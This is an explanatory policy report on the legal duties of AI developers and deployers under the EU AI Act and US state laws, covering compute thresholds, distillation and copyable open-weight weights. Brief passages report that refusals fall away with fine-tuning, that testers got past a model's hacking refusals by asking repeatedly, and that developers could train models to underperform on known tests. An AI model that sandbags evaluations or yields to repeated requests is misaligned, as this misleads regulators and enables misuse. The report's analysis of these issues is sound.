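# Dividing legal duties between AI developers and deployers, and enforcing limits on models that can be copied

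## Models, weights and the companies that handle them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model usually passes through several companies before it affects people. One company trains it, and others may retrain it for a particular trade, store its files, run it on rented machines or build it into a product. AI laws divide duties among these companies, such as testing and documenting the model, reporting accidents and paying for harm. Some laws and proposals also restrict certain models altogether. The European Union does most of this in one statute, the AI Act, which it amended in July 2026. The United States has a mixture of state laws, federal powers and bills that have not passed. Both face the practical difficulty that a model is a set of computer files, which anyone who has them can copy.

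### Weights, models and systems

A general-purpose AI model is software that can write, translate, answer questions or produce computer code, and that learned to do so from examples instead of hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how data pass through layers of small processing units, where each connection between two units has a strength called its "weight". During training, an algorithm measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions on enough text, the weights hold patterns of grammar, fact and argument. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

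Training leaves the developer with a very long list of numbers, called weights. Nobody chose them one by one, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the model has a dangerous ability, so companies and regulators have to find out what a model does mainly by testing it. But anyone who has the weights, the specification of how they fit together (the architecture) and suitable chips can run the model without understanding the weights.

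A patient or an office worker types into a window and never handles the model's weights. Ordinary software around the model adds standing instructions, looks up documents, passes the text to the model and screens the reply. The model and this software together make up an AI system. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and technical documents to find where a model ends and the rest of the system begins. It found definitions of "model" sparse and often derived from definitions of "system". Under the paper's test, a part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (for present purposes, the weights).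 The paper also includes the architecture in the model, because parameters compute nothing without it. The standing instructions fail the test, as does a database that the software consults while answering. Filters are harder to classify, because a filter that is itself a small trained network seems to pass, yet the paper elsewhere treats filters as part of the system.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it matters because publishing a model's weights does not release the filters and instructions on the developer's own servers. The distinction can also decide who is at fault. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components of the app had elicited the behaviour.

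Weights can change after the developer has finished training a model. In fine-tuning, a company trains an existing model further on examples of the behaviour it wants, which adjusts the weights. This takes far fewer examples than the original training. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes CoCounsel, a legal assistant for which lawyers and engineers refined about 30,000 legal questions over six months. A lighter method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, that modifies their effect. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model.

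Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can unintentionally weaken these refusals. Someone can also remove them deliberately and share the modified model. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, so hostility to open release does not explain the warning.

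### From Lab L to Clinic D

In an invented example, Lab L trains Model M, which has 400 billion parameters, on 12.5 trillion words or word-pieces and publishes the weights. Host H, a website that stores models, offers the weights for download. Firm F downloads M, trains it further for medical work and uploads the result to H. Clinic D builds F's version into a system it uses with patients.

L is the developer, F is a modifier, and D is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities. F's version is a derivative of M. Statutes divide these roles more finely, and the AI Act adds its own central role, the provider.

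| | Sees | Does not see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab L | M's training data and L's own test results | What F, D or anyone else does with the weights | Its own later releases |
| Firm F | M's weights and whatever L chose to document | L's training data, as a rule; D's patients | The weights of its own version, safeguards included |
| Host H | The files, their labels and its own download records | What happens on a downloader's machine | Which files it goes on offering |
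| Clinic D | Patients' messages and the replies | Most of how L and F trained and tested | Instructions, filters, staff checks, and whether to use the system at all |
| Patients | The reply | Nearly everything behind it | Their own message |

Much of this picture comes from *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), although the paper does not treat the host as a separate party and calls a company in F's position a "deployer". Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their models' weak points but not how the models are used. The companies that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. Professional users such as D understand their own setting best but may know nothing of a defect that arose earlier in the chain. Commercial secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from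 being passed down the chain.

Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. Suppose M reliably declines to recommend drug doses. F's extra training weakens that safeguard without F noticing, and D, having read L's test results, installs no filter. A patient then gets a dangerous dose recommendation, even though each company can point to something sensible it did.

Real chains are longer and messier. Hugging Face, the best-known site of H's kind, holds more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of the site's downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given a further round of general training, and 4% to compressed copies. About 7% of downloads went to models at least two modifications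 away from the original. A clinic using one of these may have no practical way to learn whose model it is.

Some hosts, such as H, only store files, whereas a cloud company that runs a model for its customers can also cut off their access to computing power. Users of open weights generally need one kind of host or the other. An article in Tech Policy Press names Hugging Face as a host for the files, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as providers of servers.

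### Hosted and open-weight models

If Lab L had kept M on its own servers, M would be a hosted model. F and D would send it text over the internet and get text back. L could scan the requests, cut off an abusive customer, quickly add a filter or switch M off. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes how developers sell fine-tuning as a service on their own machines. F might therefore still have its own version of M, but L would keep the altered weights. Some arrangements fall in between. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Microsoft lets customers tune the weights of its MAI models through outside platforms such as Baseten and Fireworks.

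L published M's weights instead, which makes M an open-weight model. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what the developer permanently loses: the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The safeguards that remain inside the weights are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the hacking tasks AISI gave it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

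Some buyers want L to lose this control. Clinic D can run F's version on its own machines, so that no patient's message goes back to L and L cannot alter or retire the underlying model. But L cannot repair it either. If L finds a flaw in M and publishes corrected weights, D benefits only if F repeats its training on the corrected model and D then installs the result. Tse and colleagues note that nothing guarantees either step.

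A model can go from hosted-only to downloadable within days. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until the weights came out on 4 November, an order to Moonshot could have taken the model out of use. Such an order would now stop only Moonshot's own service, and downloaded copies would keep running.

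### What a copy costs

At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Model M's 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, or 6,400 gigabits. They fit on a one-terabyte drive, and a connection that carries one gigabit per second can send them in about 1 hour 47 minutes. Engineers can compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At four bits per parameter, M shrinks to 200 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes to send. In a day, the same connection could send 13 full copies or 54 compressed ones, and each recipient could then send copies to others.

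M is not a large model by the standards of late 2026. The Korean-language *Kimi K3.1 Pro Costs 2.8 Times Less per Task Than Opus 5.5* (Song, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times M's size. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still take only a little over three hours to send.

Running a copy is harder than making one. The weights must fit in the memory of fast chips, and an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes. M in full therefore needs at least ten H100s and the compressed version at least three, not counting working space. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a danger from well-resourced actors. That conclusion becomes less reassuring over time, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) finds that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best performance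 available at a given time within a year or less.

### How close open-weight models are

As of December 2026, the best models that people can download are about three months behind the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Copying therefore concerns legislators more than it would if downloadable models were weak. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

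Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 of the 93 days had passed since then. The lag shows no clear trend. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model almost exactly M's size, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, reported an average lag of four months since January, compared with about three months in its October 2025 report. All these figures compare models that the public can use. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag behind the strongest existing model is probably greater.

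Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, the ability that worries governments most now. In October 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months for Z.AI's GLM-5.3. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

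A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before all users have received them. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

A rule that works through the developer of a closed model therefore delays wider access to its capabilities by some months. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare. After that, comparable capabilities are available in open-weight models whose safeguards anyone with modest skill can remove. Policy has been slow to account for this. The White House's voluntary review of new models covers certain closed ones but reportedly did not extend to open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That same month, seven of the ten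 most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures reported by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that legal controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

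Legislators therefore face three questions, which Model M illustrates. Should the law cover only M, or also F's retrained version and a compressed copy that a stranger made in an afternoon? Who should have to test, warn and pay, when L knows the model, F changed it and only D deals with patients? And if an authority decides that M should not be in circulation, what can it do about the copies that L no longer holds?

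## Defining which models a law covers

A law that attaches special duties or prohibitions to some AI models needs a test to identify them among the millions in circulation. The models that meet the test form the law's restricted class. Legislators have used or proposed tests based on the computing used to build a model, its measured abilities, a decision by an authority, the developer's revenue, the model's purpose or likely output, and its country of origin. A good test produces a result before the weights are public and relies on evidence that an outsider can check. The tests that best meet these two criteria tend to be the least informative about how dangerous a model is.

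### Training compute

Most current laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate it. The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on these guidelines, but they do not bind the courts.

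One method starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word-pieces in the training text. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the algorithm corrects the weights. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Model M is dense, so its total is:

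6 × (4×10^11) × (1.25×10^13) = 3×10^25 FLOP

The other method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes that an H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half of it. At that rate, training M would take about 17 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 70 days. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30%, and even an estimate 30% too low, 2.1×10^25 operations, would put M above the EU's higher threshold.

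Lab L holds nearly all the evidence. If it rented its chips, the cloud company's bills could confirm the chip-hours, but not what the chips were used for. Publishing the weights helps a little, because anyone can then count M's parameters. Nobody outside L can count the training tokens, but L might find a false figure hard to defend. To stay below 10^25 FLOP, L would have had to train M on fewer than about 4.2 trillion tokens, whereas the Commission's examples include models with under two billion parameters that were trained on 36 trillion.

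The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps identify general-purpose AI models, whose providers owe basic duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The AI Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and range of tasks, which a company cannot easily check. The Commission therefore uses an indicative criterion, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is still excluded because its use is so narrow. An unusually versatile model can qualify even if its training compute was below the threshold.

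The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, concerns models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. M's training compute is three times the threshold.

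A developer cannot stay below the compute threshold by splitting training into stages, because the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private training data. It does not count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments or generating publicly available data. A developer can still stop just short of the threshold or shift work into the categories that do not count.

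### Notice and rebuttal in the EU

L must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after M reaches the 10^25 threshold or L learns that it will. Developers book their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. L could therefore have to give notice months before anyone can download M. The notice must state the compute to two significant figures, here 3.0×10^25, and explain the estimate.

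L can use the same notice to argue that M, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. L must prove this, normally with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also considers how far M exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must manage. This is sensible for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. L's duties continue unless and until the Commission tells L that it accepts the argument. If the facts behind that decision later change substantially, L must notify the Commission again.

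The rebuttal relies on a relative standard, "most advanced", and the European Commission expects that level to rise as models improve. A developer that finishes an equally capable model two years after M might therefore persuade the Commission that its model is not among the most advanced. But the new model could do just as much harm as M, unless the world's defences had improved in the meantime.

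### The American line and the revenue test

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and M falls well below it. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. L would have to add 7×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute used in M's original training, for the statute to cover M.

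New York first used a different definition in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. According to a client alert on JD Supra, that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from them, if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, usually to get similar abilities from a smaller model.

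New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition and omits the distillation clause. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute threshold, counts later training the same way and does not mention distillation. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

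All three states also define a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue affects only how much a developer must do, not whether its model is in the restricted class. In California, for example, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but only a large one must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

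Revenue is easy to verify from accounts and tax filings, and the test spares small companies the heavier paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory with billions from investors and few sales stays in the lighter tier, and one that gives its model weights away may have few sales because it does so. A developer cannot avoid the heavier tier by splitting into several companies, because the test counts affiliates' revenue. But since the test uses the previous year's figures, a fast-growing developer can stay in the lighter tier for up to a year after its revenue passes the threshold.

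The U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tries to address this by also considering spending. It defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Because the bill requires both, a laboratory that spends $5 billion and earns almost nothing would still not qualify. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft went further and would not have counted a developer with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer.

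| | Compute line | Distilled models | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25: presumed systemic risk | Parent's training excluded; private data generation counted | Not part of the compute test |
| California, New York (amended), Illinois | Over 10^26, later training included | Not mentioned | Over $500 million revenue for heavier duties |
| New York (original) | Over 10^26 and over $100 million of compute | Covered if compute cost over $5 million | Compute-based test |
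| Federal FRONTIER bill | Over 10^26, later training included | Not mentioned | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers |

These tests do not match the statutes' purpose. New York's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), concerns death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model's ability to contribute to such an incident does not affect whether it counts as a frontier model.

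### A small model trained on M's answers

Suppose Company R, a rival of L, downloads M and has it write 2 trillion tokens of answers and explanations. R trains a new 20-billion-parameter model, N, on that text, and N turns out to be nearly as good as M at the tasks that worry legislators. Its training takes:

6 × (2×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 2.4×10^23 FLOP

N is just above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. It is about one-fortieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about one four-hundredth of the American threshold.

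If R keeps the text private, the European Commission also counts the computing that M used to write it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 2 trillion tokens from M add 1.6×10^24 FLOP, for a total of about 1.8×10^24. That is still below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. But the Commission also counts discarded drafts. If R had generated ten answers for each one it kept, the total would be about 1.6×10^25, and N would be presumed to pose systemic risk. R could then publish all the generated text, which would remove that computing from the count and return N's total to 2.4×10^23.

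N's classification therefore depends on how many drafts R discarded and whether R published the text, though neither affects what N can do. The 3×10^25 FLOP used to train M, the source of most of N's ability, does not count in any of these cases. It would count if R had started from M's weights and trimmed them instead of training a new model, although a separate one-third rule determines when a company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties.

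If L made N itself, the answer is less clear. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life and mentions distillation among the techniques involved, so N might share M's classification. But the annex on compute excludes the parent's training, and the guidelines do not explain how to reconcile the two passages.

New York's original clause would not have covered N either, because M is itself below 10^26. Even with a larger parent, N would probably have cost too little to be covered. Assuming $2 per chip-hour and the same chip performance as before, its training run costs about $270,000, far below the $5 million floor. A much lower floor would cover N, but also a great many harmless models, since developers routinely train small models on the output of larger ones. Evidence would also be hard to obtain. R ran M on its own machines, so L has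 no record of the requests, and the regulator would have to get the training data from R or infer the parent from N's behaviour.

### Measured capability and official designation

A capability test would cover N for the right reason, that N can do what M can do. The regulator would have to decide which abilities matter and how well a model must perform, then test for them. It would need the developer's cooperation to test a hosted model. Anyone with enough chips can test an open-weight model, but only after its release, which is too late to prevent copying.

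The tests are less reliable than a compute figure. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why by comparing general-purpose models with older AI built for one job. Someone testing a tool that predicts loan defaults knows its task and likely inputs, and can compare its predictions with real outcomes. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers use fixed sets of questions, which often have little in common with the work people give the model. The law may therefore cover a model that scores high but is harmless in practice. A low score may mean only that the testers did not find the right way to ask, or that the developer trained the model to do badly on a known test.

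Sun and colleagues describe a framework that identifies general-purpose models by four groups of abilities, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, instead of by compute. That would make the EU's lower category more accurate, but a model with broad abilities is not necessarily dangerous. The Commission can add benchmarks to the Act's criteria for systemic risk by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), it can draw on six reports that its Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 on matters including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February 2026 that an internal note had listed work on systemic-risk criteria among the items to de-prioritise.

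In the meantime, the EU can cover models like N by designating them. The Commission may classify a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users, as well as compute. The provider holds much of the evidence, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and evaluate models itself.

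Designation is flexible, but it depends on someone noticing the model. R's additional duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision, and by then N might have been on Hugging Face for months. R could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new reasons. If the uploader were anonymous, the Commission would not know whom to inform. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the 10^25 threshold and failed to notify it. The duties then date back to the crossing, and the provider may be fined.

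### Purpose, output and country of origin

Wang and colleagues prefer regulating uses to regulating models. They argue that one model may draft contracts, screen job applicants and write children's stories, and that these uses share only the model's technical properties, such as size and compute, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems work largely in this way. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system's intended purpose is whatever its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, all of which the regulator can read. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a recruitment tool that ranks candidates would be high-risk, but one that finds discriminatory wording in a job advertisement would not, even though the same model could power both.

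A provider could try to avoid the high-risk duties by describing its system more narrowly. The draft guidance limits this by treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. A provider can still exclude those uses, which may be the right result for a product sold to clinics or employers, because the duty then depends on what the seller says the product is for. The test is much weaker against hacking or weapons, because nobody advertises a model for those purposes, and a person who downloads M for one of them need not publish any instructions.

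A law can define which systems it covers by what they are likely to produce, as the EU's new ban on certain sexual imagery partly does. The regulator must test outputs and judge whether the safeguards are reasonable. A provider can keep its system outside the law's scope with good filters. But a model's likely output depends on who is running it, and a strict version of the test would cover almost any capable open-weight model.

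A law could also define the models it covers by country of origin, and some American proposals single out Chinese models. A regulator would have to decide whether origin depends on the developer's headquarters, its owners, the place of training or the source of the weights. Company registers help with the first two, but if an American firm retrains a Chinese model and releases it under a new name, only the firm's records or a technical comparison may reveal where the weights came from. A developer could also release a model through a foreign subsidiary. Because origin does not measure what a model can do, the test would cover harmless models from the named country and miss dangerous ones from elsewhere. It might make sense as a measure against foreign control of software.

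The EU and New York mostly avoid the problem by basing coverage on where a model is available or in use. The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

### Whether to move the compute line

Published counts of the models above 10^25 FLOP disagree. Tech Jack Solutions, a trade website, reported that Epoch AI's public database contained 12 notable models above that threshold in April 2026. Its next report, *Epoch AI May 7 Data*, gave a figure of more than 30, taken from another outlet. New releases are unlikely to explain such a jump within weeks, so the two figures probably reflect different inclusion rules, and neither supports a precise trend. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026)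 reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

The 10^23 threshold covers far more models. The Commission calculated the compute for eight models, most of them with between 600 million and 4 billion parameters, and only one was clearly below the threshold. Fewer models can have passed 10^26, because on the Commission's assumptions about chips, reaching it takes about 56 million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips running for nearly eight months.

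The European Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold by April 2026, when its online summary still gave that figure, and Mayer Brown's account of the July amendments mentions no change to it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission could change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the statute. According to LexisNexis, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi found in April that it had not committed to an update.

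The argument for compute is mostly practical. Developers can estimate this single number before training, and using it spares most small companies a difficult examination of their models. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability but considers it the most suitable criterion at present. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well but is hard for outsiders to verify.

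Critics reply that better training methods make any fixed number outdated. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves each year. After two years, a model as capable as M would take 7.5×10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU line. Distillation can make this happen sooner, as Model N shows. Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer chips catch up with the best models within a year or less, which suggests that the problem is real. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more unremarkable models above the line.

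A fixed compute threshold therefore covers some large models that are unremarkable and misses some small ones that are capable, and moving it can correct only one of these errors. Raising it exempts the unremarkable large models but also more of the capable small ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER bill allows an official to raise the 10^26 threshold but never to lower it. The official must consider more efficient algorithms, even though efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold.

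The right threshold depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to track the few most advanced models, which is the aim of California's yearly review, has to rise. One meant to contain a fixed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, has to fall as methods improve, and will eventually cover more models than any authority can supervise. California's legislature accepts in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

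Compute is still worth using as a first filter, because it is the only one of these tests that an authority can use to decide which unfinished models to examine before release. But models like N call for a second test. The EU has one, designation, although it may be slow. The definitions in the three state laws have no equivalent, so they exclude any model below 10^26 FLOP, whatever it can do.

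## Naming the responsible party, including after a model is modified

Once a model is in a restricted class, someone must be responsible for it. If one company builds and hosts the model and nobody else alters it, that company is clearly responsible. Model M, however, has passed through Lab L, Host H, Firm F and Clinic D, and each could plausibly say that another is responsible. To settle this, statutes define roles and attach duties to them. A company can hold several roles at once, and it can acquire a new one by renaming or altering what it received.

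### Roles in the AI Act

The AI Act's central role is the provider. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A company can also become the provider of an AI system by putting it into service under its own name. If company A hires company B to build a model and A then releases it, the European Commission regards A as the provider.

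The other roles, defined in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, are for people who handle what a provider has made. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. An importer is located in the EU and places on the market a system that bears the name of someone established outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU.

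All three definitions refer to AI systems, not models. A general-purpose model therefore has a provider but no importer, distributor or deployer of its own, so a company like H, which passes on only a model's weights, has no obvious role.

A model and the system built around it can have different providers, each with its own duties, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out. L is the provider of M. D, the deployer in the example, built its own system around F's version of M. If D puts that system into service under its own name, even just for its own patients, D is both the system's provider and its deployer. If D had bought the finished product from a supplier, it would be only the deployer.

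### Placing on the market

A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only when it places the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", and supplying it for free can count. The European Commission lists many ways to do this, including uploading the weights to a public repository, selling access over the internet, copying the model onto a customer's machines and building it into a mobile app. L placed M on the market when it uploaded the weights to H.

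A company can also place a model on the market without giving it to anyone. The Commission's list includes a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises the question of internal models in connection with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. It is much less clear whether the Commission's wording covers a model that a laboratory uses only for research than whether it covers a bank's internal credit model.

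If L is outside the EU, it must appoint an authorised representative established there before it releases M. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers requests from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. If the representative has reason to think L is breaching its duties, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

This gives the authorities someone they can reach, but providers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model poses systemic risk. L needs one because M is above the 10^25 threshold. Company R, which trained the small but capable Model N on M's answers, would not need one if it gave N away under a suitable licence and the Commission had not designated N as posing systemic risk.

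A foreign developer can also avoid being the provider by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A sentence in L's licence could make a small German software firm responsible for documenting and testing a 400-billion-parameter model that it did not train. This gives the firm a strong reason to choose another model. But the rule covers only companies that build the model into a system, and the guidelines do not explain who the provider is when people in the EU download the weights despite the exclusion.

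### How a deployer or distributor becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when responsibility for a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants or emergency patients, passes to another party. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including one based on a general-purpose model, so that the system becomes high-risk.

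Suppose a clinic buys a general office assistant to draft letters, and its staff start using it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The clinic has changed the system's purpose to one on the Act's high-risk list, so it takes on the provider's duties, even though nobody has changed the weights or written any code. The assistant's maker stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still supply information and reasonable technical access unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

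Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it when assessing the system's compliance with the law, and if it affects that compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition does not mention computing, so a one-line change to the assistant's standing instructions could qualify. This test suits products with a documented purpose, but it is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the chain.

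According to Mayer Brown, the July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The amendments left the rebranding rule in place, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

### Developers and deployers in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about people in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Byte Back, a law blog, it replaces a broader 2024 act that never came into force.

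A deployer is a person doing business in Colorado who deploys this technology. "Developer" is broader than in ordinary speech and includes anyone who offers, sells, leases or licenses the technology, so a reseller that would be a distributor in the EU is a developer in Colorado. It also includes anyone who makes a component intended for such technology, or who deliberately and substantially modifies an existing technology in a way that brings it under the law.

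Under the statute, an earlier developer no longer counts as a developer if an unaffiliated person modifies the technology in a way that changes its intended, documented, marketed or contracted use. The maker of a component also does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into a covered product without the maker's actual knowledge.

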